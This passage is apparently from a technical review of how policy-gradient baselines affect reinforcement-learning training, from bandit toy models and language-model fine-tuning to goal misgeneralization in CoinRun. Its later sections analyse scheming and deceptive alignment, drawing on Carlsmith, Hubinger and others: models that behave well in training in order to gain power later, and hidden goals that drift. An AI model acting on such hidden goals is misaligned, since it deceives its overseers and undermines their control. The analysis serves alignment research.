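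The most surprising finding was how much the starting policy mattered. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer, so that the first actions barely depend on what the robot observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The bandit failures also depended heavily on the starting policy. An entropy bonus did not help on most of the robots, and Andrychowicz and colleagues conjecture that a well-chosen starting policy already provided enough exploration.

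### Advantages in language-model training

Engineers who train language models often leave out the critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that a critic is usually about as large as the model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and that errors in its predictions feed into the policy's updates. Using the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline requires nothing extra when the model already writes several responses per question. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that a small group gives a noisy baseline. With eight responses and a model that is right half the time, the group average has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

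Most comparisons of group baselines don't separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of having more responses to learn from. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) separates them. The model writes eight responses, but only the first enters the gradient, and the other seven are used only to compute its advantage. Replacing the raw reward with the advantage slightly improved three models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in both training and testing. On the harder MATH set, Qwen and LLaMA improved slightly on the training problems, while OLMo hardly changed.

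*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) used the same technique and found that the advantage made training less stable and did not improve test accuracy. It suggests that the gains earlier work attributed to the advantage came from the additional responses.

Neither result is surprising if wrong answers score 0, as they usually do, because the raw reward then never reinforces them. Neither study gave wrong answers a positive reward, the condition under which a run can get stuck on the bad arm of the two-arm bandit. The studies also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which could cause some of the instability.

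*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports a larger benefit. On GSM8K, with a small, 360-million-parameter model, using advantages kept the policy's entropy from collapsing. The listed settings include only one random seed, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Newer work has partly overturned the finding that normalising advantages matters little. *Part I* (2025), a study of common tricks in training models to reason, found that dropping the division by the standard deviation made training more stable when nearly all responses earned the same reward, the case in which the division inflates updates most. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removed normalisation from PPO with a critic. Reward on the training problems stayed about the same, and accuracy improved on AIME 2025, the validation set. With normalisation, the advantages kept growing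 as the model came close to solving all its training problems. The simulated robots in the earlier work trained for only one or two million steps and were probably seldom so close to perfect.

Other researchers have tried to improve the critic instead of removing it. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports consistent gains over GRPO and PPO on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also checks each method's advantages against near-exact ones computed by extensive sampling, much as Ilyas and colleagues checked gradients. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) trains robot-control models that output actions in chunks. A critic with a separate estimate for each action had lower error and led to higher success rates than one with a single estimate for the whole chunk. The developers of each method ran these comparisons themselves, but the direction of the effect agrees with the older MuJoCo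 studies.

### Which policies the agents learned

Studies like these could easily miss a baseline that makes some runs get stuck. Andrychowicz and colleagues score each combination of settings by the median of three runs, so a single stuck run does not lower the score much. If each run has a 10% chance of getting stuck, two or more of the three get stuck only 2.8% of the time. Even these cases are hidden by the 95th percentile, which describes the best combinations.

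Small numbers of seeds cause a similar problem. Suppose that 10% of runs get stuck under one baseline and 30% under another. With five runs each, the safer baseline will have at least as many stuck runs as the other about a third of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 60 runs per baseline. Engstrom and colleagues trained enough agents to detect such a difference, but they reported average rewards, and a lower average could mean a few stuck runs or a slight loss in all of them.

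Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, give an example of better measurement, although they varied the step size and not the baseline. Their agent moves in a square with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They trained it with 800 random step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, and recorded the policy's entropy, its return, and how long each run took to find a near-optimal policy, up to a limit of 100,000 episodes.

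Training with step sizes below the best value was slow but usually succeeded, while the chance of success dropped quickly above it. The runs that took a long time all had low entropy and their returns had plateaued, so they had settled on poor behaviour. A few of them found the distant goal much later. PPO showed the same sharp drop in success. Some neural-network policies also failed with small step sizes, which Jordan and colleagues could not explain.

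This evidence supports, as far as any finite experiment can, the view that baselines change the path of training but not the final policy. Neural-network agents do commit to a policy early in training, and some recover from a poor one after a long delay. However, these studies do not show that the baseline causes such delays at a fixed step size. The Procgen experiments with environment-specific critics come closest, but those critics also reduce variance.

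Tucker and colleagues found that two unbiased baselines with similar variance led to similar rewards, which is the best support for the view that baselines change only the variance. But both baselines estimated expected returns, so neither was systematically optimistic or pessimistic, and the path view also predicts similar rewards for such a pair. Telling the views apart would require testing neural-network agents with two baselines of equal variance, one above and one below the minimum-variance baseline, as Chung and colleagues did for bandits and small grids. None of these ablations includes that test.

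The large ablation studies provide almost no test of the view that a baseline can change the final policy. TRPO is the obvious algorithm to test it on, because its steps follow the natural gradient. Tucker, Engstrom and their colleagues trained hundreds of TRPO agents between them, but with a learned critic and thousands of samples per update. For the bandit natural gradient, Mei and colleagues proved that the value baseline is safe, and large batches make training less likely to get stuck on a suboptimal policy. The good results with TRPO therefore do not count against this view.

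Even fewer studies record how the trained agents behave. *Breaking Habits* (2025) compares REINFORCE trained on action values with REINFORCE trained on advantages, and tests the agents in both the training environments and altered versions of them. These tests can detect policies that earn the same training reward but act differently in the altered environments.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one response per question and subtracts the batch average from the reward. After 700 steps, the model averaged 36.2% accuracy across three sets of mathematics problems and made 3.3 tool calls per problem. With a learning signal that was never negative, accuracy was 9.8% and the model made no tool calls. But the method trains on responses from slightly older copies of the model, so subtracting the average also changes the expected update. The results at step 700 also do not show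 where either run would have ended.

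## Gradient noise and the choice among equally rewarded policies

Many tasks have several equally good actions, a case that most convergence proofs exclude. Two routes through a maze can be equally long, or two wordings of an answer equally likely to be correct. Every mixture of the tied actions then earns the same return, so the expected gradient does not favour any of them. The starting policy, the update rule and the noise in the sampled updates can each affect how the trained policy divides its choices among them, and the baseline partly determines that noise.

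### Two arms that both pay 1

Suppose a bandit has two arms, A and B, that both pay 1, and the policy draws A with probability p, set by one logit θ. Let c = α(1 − b), the step size times the amount by which the reward exceeds the baseline. Under the ordinary gradient, drawing A moves θ by c(1 − p), and drawing B moves it by −cp. The mean is

p × c(1 − p) − (1 − p) × cp = 0

for every baseline, and the variance is c²p(1 − p).

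With a baseline of 1, c is zero and the policy never changes. Because every policy earns 1, this is also the value baseline. With any other baseline, the policy changes randomly. The table gives the average number of draws before a policy that starts at 50% puts 90% or 99% of its probability on one arm, for a step size of 0.1. The figures come from a small-step approximation, which gives about 24/c² draws for 90% and 236/c² for 99%.

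| Baseline | c | Draws until one arm has 90% | Draws until one arm has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9,600 | 94,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 | 0 | never | never |
| 2 | −0.1 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

The policy does not stay at 99% either. The logit's expected change is zero at every step and its steps are bounded, so by a standard theorem it either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. It cannot settle, because its steps do not shrink to zero near any finite value. Every run therefore comes arbitrarily close to always choosing A, later comes just as close to always choosing B, and keeps switching forever, lingering near the two extremes because the steps there are small. The learning curve is flat because the reward is always 1.

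The baseline affects how fast the policy wanders but hardly affects each arm's chance of being the first to reach 99% probability, which depends on the starting policy. If A starts at 70%, the fair-game property gives it a 59% chance of reaching 99% before B does, whatever the baseline, as long as the steps are small.

This example bears on an open question in the convergence theory. Mei and colleagues need the no-ties assumption to prove that the policy settles on a single arm, while *Small steps no more* conjectures that the algorithm also works without it. The paper's evidence is that following the exact gradient almost never leads to a mixture of tied arms. With two tied arms whose shared reward is not zero, the algorithm without a baseline gets the best reward but never settles on a policy. The conjecture can therefore hold for the reward but not for the policy.

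### The same tie under the natural gradient

The natural gradient divides each of these steps by p(1 − p), so drawing A moves the logit by c/p and drawing B moves it by −c/(1 − p). The mean is still zero. The table shows the steps for a step size of 0.5.

| Probability of A | Baseline 0, A comes up | Baseline 0, B comes up | Baseline 2, A comes up | Baseline 2, B comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
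| 90% | +0.56 | −5 | −0.56 | +5 |
| 99% | +0.51 | −50 | −0.51 | +50 |

With a baseline of 0, the policy locks on to one arm at random. The first draw raises the drawn arm's probability to 73%. From there the steps are the same as in the two-arm trap described earlier, where a run could settle on a worse arm, so 48% of runs repeat their first arm forever. The other runs switch at least once, but whichever arm is ahead always has at least some fixed chance of being drawn every time from then on. Each run therefore settles on one arm with probability 1, and by symmetry half settle on A and half on B.

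With a baseline of 2, no run settles permanently on one action. When A is at 99%, nearly every draw moves the policy about 0.5 back towards an even split. The rare draw of B moves it 50 in the other direction, and it then takes about 100 draws to return.

Small steps delay locking but do not prevent it. With c = 0.01, a policy near an even split has practically no chance of repeating one arm forever. The rarer arm's probability first has to wander down to about c, which takes roughly 30,000 draws.

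### Preferences built into the update rule

Regularization usually means adding a penalty to the objective to steer training toward some solutions over others. *Implicit regularization* is a bias toward some solutions that comes from the update rule, the starting point or the noise rather than from an added penalty. It can arise even with exact gradients.

For example, suppose there is also a third arm that pays 0, and the policy starts at 30% and 10% on the tied arms and 60% on the third. Any policy that never draws the third arm is optimal. The exact natural gradient raises the logits of both tied arms by the same amount, so it keeps their ratio of 3 to 1 and ends at 75% and 25%. The exact ordinary gradient raises each tied arm's logit in proportion to that arm's probability, so the first arm pulls ahead of the second. Because e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂) stays constant during training, the second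 arm's logit stays bounded while the first arm's grows without limit. The policy converges to always choosing the first arm, though the second arm's probability falls only in proportion to one over the square root of training time.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the general version of the natural-gradient result. With exact gradients, infinitely small steps, and finitely many states and actions, training converges to the optimal policy nearest to the starting one. The measure of nearness is the *Kakade divergence*, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in each state, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. With a single state, it is just the KL divergence. In the example, it is 0.92 for the 75/25 policy, 1.06 for an even split of the tied arms,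 and 1.20 for a policy that always picks the first arm. A policy that starts from equal probabilities therefore converges to the optimal policy with the highest entropy, when each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it.

They also show that after training for a time t, the policy is exactly the one that maximises the return minus 1/t times its divergence from the starting policy. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as explicitly penalising divergence from the starting policy.

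Baselines make no difference in this theorem because its gradients are exact. But if the policy reaches the 75/25 split and then keeps training on single draws with a baseline of 0, it converges to choosing only one of the tied arms, as in the last example.

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, prove a related result for an algorithm that learns from samples. The policy starts from equal probabilities, and a critic estimates the value of every action from one unbroken stream of experience. The algorithm has no entropy bonus and no forced exploration. With high probability, the KL divergence of the optimal policy with the highest entropy from every policy along the way stays below

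ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor.

For two tied arms and γ = 0, this limit is 1.69, which still allows the policy to put 99% on one arm. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 101, which allows the second arm's probability to be as low as 10⁻⁸⁸. The result therefore rules out complete collapse onto one tied action, but does not show that the policy ends up near an even split. Müller and Cayci likewise note that it does not identify the policy that training converges to. The guaranteed probability reaches 90% only after 100 million policy updates, so the guarantee is also weak for short runs.

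Hu and colleagues' algorithm has no baseline, and adding one would not change the policy. Each update adds the estimated value of every action to that action's logit, so a baseline would shift all the logits in a state equally, and a softmax policy depends only on the differences between logits.

### Noise as a regularizer in supervised learning

The idea that noise can affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches comes mainly from supervised learning. Large neural networks can usually fit their training data in many ways, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the network on small batches of examples, often finds solutions that do better on new data than those found by full-batch training.

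One explanation comes from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They average over the order in which the batches arrive and show that, for a small but finite learning rate α, the average path of SGD follows the gradient of a modified loss:

loss + (α/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradients)

SGD therefore behaves on average as if it were penalised for large batch gradients. If the network can fit every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the penalty influences which perfect fit SGD reaches only before it gets there. Smith and colleagues describe the average over many runs, not the path of any single run. They also assume that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch (a full pass through the data) is small, which they call an extreme approximation.

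This formula does not carry over to reinforcement learning. In the two-arm tie, the average logit never moves. Under the formula, it would drift away from zero for any baseline except 1, because the average squared length of the sampled gradient is (1 − b)²p(1 − p), which is smallest when the policy always picks the same arm. The penalty arises because SGD uses each example exactly once per epoch, which correlates the batches. A policy-gradient agent draws fresh actions from its current policy, so its batches have no such correlations.

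*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) is closer to reinforcement learning because it allows the noise to depend on the parameters in any way. It describes what SGD does after reaching a connected set of equally good solutions. Noise along the set makes the parameters wander at random, since no gradient pushes them back. When noise moves the parameters off the set, the gradient pulls them back, and because the loss is curved, these repeated displacements and returns add up to a steady drift along the set. The drift becomes visible after about 1/α² steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate α of 0.01.

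This drift can be useful. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) show in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that adding random noise to the training labels at every step steers networks towards simpler solutions in three small settings. Li and colleagues prove that in one overparametrized linear model, where only κ of the d inputs matter, label noise reduces the number of examples needed to the order of κ ln d. Noise-free gradient descent from a certain kind of starting point needs at least on the order of d examples.

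In the two-arm tie, every value of the logit is optimal, so all the noise points along the set and the policy only wanders. With more parameters, a baseline can also produce a steady drift. Suppose the logit is the product of two weights, θ = uv, as in a tiny two-layer network, and both arms still pay 1. Let s be c times the score of the drawn arm. One update changes u to u + sv and v to v + su, which gives

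new u² − new v² = (1 − s²)(u² − v²)

When s is small, each update brings the two weights closer in size, whichever arm is drawn. The logit also grows by a fraction c²p(1 − p) per draw on average, so the policy tends to become more deterministic. With a baseline of 1, s is zero and neither effect occurs. The baseline therefore sets the strength of an implicit regularizer in this toy network, but the effect is small. With c = 0.1 and u = v = 1, the logit grows by 0.2% per draw on average, while a single draw moves it by +0.05 or −0.15.

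No theorem extends this result to the policies that engineers train. Li and colleagues assume that the equally good solutions lie at finite parameter values. But when a softmax policy can also choose worse actions, it approaches the optimum only as some logits grow without limit.

### Ties and early choices in trained agents

Agents trained with REINFORCE choose unevenly between equally good actions. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained policies to walk to a goal on a seven-by-seven grid, where two moves often lead to the goal equally fast. He scored how lopsided the policies were between such moves, using a measure that would average 0.5 if every possible split were equally likely. The policies scored between 0.70 and 0.81, or between 0.54 and 0.67 when trained with an entropy term that rewards equal use of equally good moves.

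The split mattered a little when the agent met new goal positions. After training on a single layout, the policies reached the goal in 89% of new layouts without the entropy term and 94% with it, but successful walks wasted 3.4 moves with the term and 1.5 without it. The lopsided splits could come from noise that wanders towards the extremes, but the exact ordinary gradient also favours whichever tied action is ahead. Charniak did not vary the baseline, so his results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

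In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) recorded when each training run settled on its strategy. They simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career in which harder work pays more each year but gradually damages the knee. In the main experiment, the division of time between tasks was fixed and the agent learned only how hard to work. They computed the best plan by working backwards from the last year. It is steady low effort, which leaves the knee's meniscus at 0.79 of its original condition.

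Within the first 10,000 of a million training steps, eight of ten runs chose maximum effort for the start of the career. All eight kept that strategy and ended with nearly identical effort schedules, which left the meniscus at 0.52. The other two runs had not committed to that strategy and ended at 0.64 and 0.83. Shortening the simulated career during training from 49 years to 30, 20 or 13 did not change the strategy that most runs learned.

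Maass and Janzen then changed the starting policy so that every run began with an effort of about 0.2, close to the best plan. Four of ten runs avoided the maximum-effort strategy, up from two. They had decided in advance that six would confirm their account and three or fewer would refute it, so the result was inconclusive. In a second simulation, of a basketball player's career, only four of ten runs adopted the early-effort strategy, three ended near the best plan, and three ended in between.

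The study shows that a run can settle on a lasting strategy in the first 1% of training. It is weaker evidence about whether noise decides between equally rewarded policies, because its strategies are not equally good. Maass and Janzen prove, for a simplified problem with a short career, that the *expected* first update already favours high effort. The average gradient therefore probably explains why most runs went the same way, and noise may explain the exceptions. Maass and Janzen also suggest that the very first update decided the outcome, but the training logs cannot confirm this, because 10,000 steps cover about five rounds of data collection and several hundred gradient steps. Every run used the same kind of baseline, a running average of past rewards.

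### How much of this concerns baselines

The claim that a baseline acts as a regularizer has been proven only for small examples like the tied arms and the two-weight network above. The theorems on high-entropy and nearest policies don't cover baselines, and none of the experiments vary them. Extending the claim to neural-network agents is an inference. Testing it would require training many agents on a task with known ties, changing only the level of the baseline, and recording how each agent divides its choices. Charniak's grid would be a good place to start because it needs little compute.

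The nearest evidence from language models is in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, which reports that weighting successes more than failures collapses the policy's entropy, because correct solutions are few and similar. It also reports that weighting failures too heavily shrinks the updates to a single direction. The first finding agrees with the bandit account, in which a low baseline makes a policy commit to one action. The paper explains the entropy collapse with a formula that adds a term proportional to the entropy times the difference between the two weights. This formula has the same gap as the one from Wu and colleagues, so it does not explain the effect for on-policy training with small steps.

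When rewards are random, no baseline can remove all the noise that pushes a policy toward one of two equally rewarded methods. Suppose each method is correct half the time, and a correct answer scores 1. The noise in the update is proportional to the average of (r − b)², which is 0.5 with no baseline and 0.25 with the value baseline of 0.5, so the best baseline only halves the variance. At a step size of 0.1, a policy that starts evenly split takes about 4,800 draws to put 90% probability on one method without a baseline and about 9,600 with the best one. Averaging 100 responses per update would reduce the variance a hundredfold.

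Exact ties are rare outside designed tasks, but gradient noise can also affect which arm a policy settles on first when the rewards are nearly equal. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.99, and training starts from an evenly split policy, using the ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1. With no baseline, about 28% of runs reach 99% probability on the slightly worse arm before they reach it on the better one. With a baseline of 0.9, practically none do. The runs that settle on the worse arm would eventually switch, but their reward is only 1% below the best, so an engineer watching the learning curve would have little reason to keep training.

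## What baselines imply for the dispositions a trained agent acquires

Two policies that earn the same reward in training can behave differently elsewhere. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that has always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level may have learned to fetch the coin, or just to run to the right. Its behavior doesn't show which until the coin is moved. A *disposition* is a stable tendency of this kind, which shows in how a trained agent behaves outside training. Researchers who study whether AI systems might learn unintended goals care more about dispositions than about training reward, and several of their arguments depend on how policy-gradient updates work.

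The earlier results suggest that the baseline shapes the agent's goals, because it affects which actions training reinforces early on, and early reinforcement shapes what the agent comes to pursue. This argument works when the competing dispositions lead to different actions during training, since the baseline has almost no way to favor one disposition over another if they lead to the same actions.

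### Two arguments from training to goals

One way to predict an agent's goals starts from the expected gradient. The average update increases expected reward, so enough training should produce whatever scores highest, and one can ask which goals would make an agent score highest. Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument of this type in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In this argument, once a model understands how its training works, the easiest way to raise its reward further may be to give it a long-term goal that good behaviour in training would serve. Many goals would work, so one of them may be close to the model's existing goals.

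Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a related "behavioral selection model" in December 2025. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, examines which patterns of thinking lead to actions that get those same patterns selected. The candidates include patterns that aim at reward, patterns that seek long-term power and treat selection as a means to it, and an unsystematic set of rules of thumb that happen to fit the training tasks. At the optimum, all of these produce the same behaviour in training. The baseline doesn't affect these arguments, because it cancels out of the expected update.

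The other approach starts from the sampled updates. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that an agent trained this way will not usually come to value reward for its own sake. For example, suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. The robot may learn that it could trigger an update by pressing the button, but no past update has strengthened a tendency to press it. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the same point by arguing that reinforcement learning is more like breeding the dogs that sit and killing the ones that don't than like training a dog to sit by giving it biscuits.

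On this second approach, the baseline should matter a great deal, because it determines whether a given reward strengthens or weakens what produced it. Yet Turner and Ringer both write as if reward alone determined this. Ringer's dog example has an implicit baseline, because the rule that dogs that sit breed and the others die corresponds to a baseline between the two rewards. With a baseline below both rewards, all the dogs would breed, and those that sit would have larger litters.

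Carlsmith comes closer to the actual update in a thought experiment. An altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts his brain, making whatever he just did more likely when he stacks "better-than-expected" and less likely when he stacks worse than expected. The expected performance is the value baseline. Carlsmith doubts that the man's values would stay the same, since he might well learn to love good brickwork. If its expectation were far too low, the machine would also reinforce sloppy stacking and whatever the man was thinking about at the time.

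### An objection to the advantage itself

Turner and Einhorn (2023) discuss baselines in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* and call the standard advantage formula "pretty messed up". In their example, a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The value estimate jumps to whichever reward came last. Each time the model switches from "party" to "wedding", "wedding" looks 0.5 better than expected and gains probability again, so its logit grows without limit.

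One proposal is to replace the value baseline with an estimate of the chosen word's own value. A word then stops gaining probability once this estimate matches its reward, and the policy settles at choosing "wedding" about 62% of the time. In a small test, a tiny transformer played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO learned the best strategy immediately. With the new formula, the policy kept mixing its actions. Its results were inconsistent across ten trials, and it may have drifted slowly towards choosing at random.

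One commenter blamed the learning rate of the value estimate rather than the advantage, but the outcome doesn't depend on the estimate fluctuating. With an exact value baseline, the reward for "wedding" still exceeds the policy's average by 0.5(1 − p), where p is the probability of "wedding", so its logit keeps growing, in line with the expected gradient. The new formula ends on a different policy because it subtracts a quantity that depends on the chosen action, which changes the expected update. The example is therefore evidence for the undisputed point that changing the update rule can change what the agent ends up doing. It provides little evidence about ordinary baselines, and the test did not measure behaviour outside the game.

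Whether agents come to pursue reward is still disputed. The writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) asked for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. In 2025 Turner qualified his position. He had not realised in 2022 that a language model's pretraining on text would let it think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and he now thinks that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts. This matters for baselines because the sampled-update argument depends on what the policy tries early and how soon it stops trying other things.

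### Committing before the alternatives have had a chance

Suppose the agent follows one of two strategies in each CoinRun episode, going to the coin or running right, and a single logit sets the probability of each. The coin is at the right-hand end in 98% of the training levels. Going to the coin always earns 1, while running right earns 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest. Training starts with the two strategies equally likely and uses the ordinary gradient with a step size of 0.1. The table shows the share of training runs in which the probability of running right reaches 99% before the probability of going to the coin does. The figures use the small-step approximation from the earlier example of two nearly equal arms.

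| Levels with a moved coin | Baseline | Episodes per update | Runs that first settle on running right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 1 | 14% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 1 | practically none |
| 2% | none | 100 | practically none |
| 5% | none | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | none | 1 | practically none |
| 0% | none or 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

Without a baseline, nearly every episode strengthens whichever strategy the agent used, and the two strategies differ on only one level in fifty. With a baseline of 0.9, each rare failure gets nine times the weight of a success.

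A training run that converges to a policy of running right still earns 98% of the maximum reward, but that policy would earn almost nothing in a test where the coin is always on the left.

The first step of the argument holds up in this example. The baseline changes the odds of committing to a strategy, and the strategy determines behaviour outside training. But the other rows show that larger batches or a few more levels with a moved coin have the same effect. Real agents also learn to move right and to notice coins at the same time, in the same network, rather than picking a strategy once per episode, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for CoinRun.

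### What a successful episode strengthens

Most of the actions in an episode may have nothing to do with its outcome. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, points out that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces commands that did nothing for the task as strongly as the commands that completed it.

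Suppose an agent sometimes begins by listing every password file it can find, and that this habit has no effect on its success. The habit's frequency then drifts at random, like the choice between tied arms in the last section. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and failures earn 0, the average of (r − b)² falls from 0.9 with no baseline to 0.09 with the value baseline, which cuts the typical drift to about a third. The habit's final frequency depends on where it started and on this drift.

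The baseline also affects when the drift stops. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes how the advantages fall to nearly zero and the gradients vanish when all the responses in a group earn the same reward. The paper treats this as a fault because the model stops learning. But once a model has mastered its training tasks, the vanishing gradients also mean that reward stops changing its habits, which would keep drifting without a baseline.

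*Credit Where It Matters* tries to fix this problem by tracking which files each command reads and writes, then applying the advantage only along the chain of dependencies that leads to the result. In its reward curves, GRPO improved at first and later lost much of the gain, while the new method fluctuated but stayed higher late in training. The paper cautions that the curves alone do not prove that credit assignment caused GRPO's decline. The curves also measure only reward, not whether the method leaves agents with fewer irrelevant habits.

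PPO usually uses its critic to predict later rewards as well as to provide a baseline, so the critic's errors can bias the policy gradient as well as change its variance. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that the policy and critic of the same CoinRun agent learned different substitutes for the coin. The policy learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location.

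Suppose a critic wrongly raises its estimate by 0.1 with each of ten steps to the right, from 0 to 1, in a level where the coin is elsewhere. The agent reaches the end and earns nothing. With complete returns, the first step to the right gets an advantage of 0, which is correct. With generalized advantage estimation and λ = 0.9, it gets +0.30, because the estimator gives the increases along the way more weight than the drop at the end. Training would then strengthen running right in levels that ought to discourage it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for language models, says more generally that such methods "sometimes implicitly redefine the reward function".

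### Dispositions that act alike in training

The argument from baselines fails in the harder cases that worry Carlsmith and Mallen, where two dispositions lead to the same actions throughout training. Any small parameter change that leaves every action's probability the same in every training situation also leaves every log-probability the same, so the score has no component in that direction. REINFORCE multiplies the score by r − b, so neither the reward nor the baseline can push the parameters in that direction.

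In a toy version of CoinRun, the relative size of two cues determines how much the agent learns to rely on each. The logit for going right is a "coin weight" times a coin cue plus a "side weight" times a side cue. The coin cue is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The side cue is always 2, and represents a plain pull to the right that the network detects more easily. In training the coin is always on the right, so each update changes the side weight by twice as much as the coin weight. The baseline affects the size and sign of each update, but not this ratio.

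The table shows how the policy behaves once training has raised the probability of going right to 95%. Every row is the same for every baseline.

| Training method | Coin on the right (training) | Goes right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps, both weights start at 0 | 95% | 86% |
| Adam, both weights start at 0 | 95% | 73% |
| Plain gradient steps, coin weight starts at 1 | 95% | 55% |

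The starting weights, the relative strength of the cues and the optimiser all change what the agent does in the new situation. The baseline changes only how long training takes to reach 95% and how directly it gets there.

This agrees with Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He considers a model that behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed, and notes that its training behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a model that really has the intended goal. Which one training produces must therefore be determined by *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others. His example is an image classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour, although shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

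Noise still lets a baseline slightly change the disposition an agent acquires. The score argument concerns infinitely small steps, but in a network with several layers, a finite step can move the agent slightly along a set of equivalent policies. This happens in the tiny two-layer network from the last section, with an effect proportional to the square of the update. Suppose the two cues are equally strong and each weight is a product of two numbers, starting at 1 × 1 for the coin and 2 × 0 for the side. The reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, the step size is 0.1, and training stops when the logit for going right reaches 5. When the coin is on the left, the agent follows it about 59% of the time with a baseline of 0.5 and about 58% with a baseline of −1. This difference is about one percentage point, whereas the starting weights in the table moved the disposition by 31 points.

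The same reasoning applies to two speculations about hidden goals. Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, notes that a model which behaves well only to gain power later would behave equally well whether it wanted to make paperclips or staples, so the content of its goal could "float around" during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that reasoning a model never uses in training may gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks to be selected. Reward cannot cause either change directly, whatever the baseline, because the score is zero for a goal or a piece of reasoning that makes no difference to any training action. Both changes would have to come from noise in shared parameters or from a penalty on large weights.

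Exact equivalence is rare, however. Carlsmith argues that a scheming model must use some of its reasoning to decide to scheme and to check whether the time has come to act, and guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of having a simpler goal. If the extra reasoning lowers its reward even slightly, the two dispositions no longer behave identically. Training then resembles choosing between two bandit arms with nearly equal rewards, where the baseline can change the odds. How much it changes them for a large network is unknown.

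### How much learned goals vary between runs

If training noise often determined which goal an agent learned, runs that differ only in their random seed should often produce agents with different goals. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on modified Procgen games and tested them where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a plausible substitute required different behaviour. The CoinRun agents usually ran past a coin in the middle of the level to the far end. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to open chests with keys, in levels with few keys and many chests, collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even when they had more keys than they needed. The researchers report that these behaviours were consistent across several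 random seeds, which suggests that they came more from the data and the network's inductive biases than from luck.

In another test, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, so they seemed to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this case with over 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

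The explanation was that images encode yellow as equal parts red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. Against a black background, roughly as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, and many had no strong preference. This is close to the two-cue example above, because both channels lead to the same line and the same reward, so reward cannot favour one of them.

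In another experiment, meant to find rare outcomes, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random play when both objects were lines in a single primary colour.

These results show that the goal an agent learns can depend on the seed alone, at least when the training data fit more than one goal. In these experiments the seed sets both the network's initial weights and the sequence of mazes, and the policy also samples its actions at random. The results do not show which of these sources of randomness matters, and the baseline could only affect the variation that comes from the sampled actions.

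### The case that data and reward matter far more

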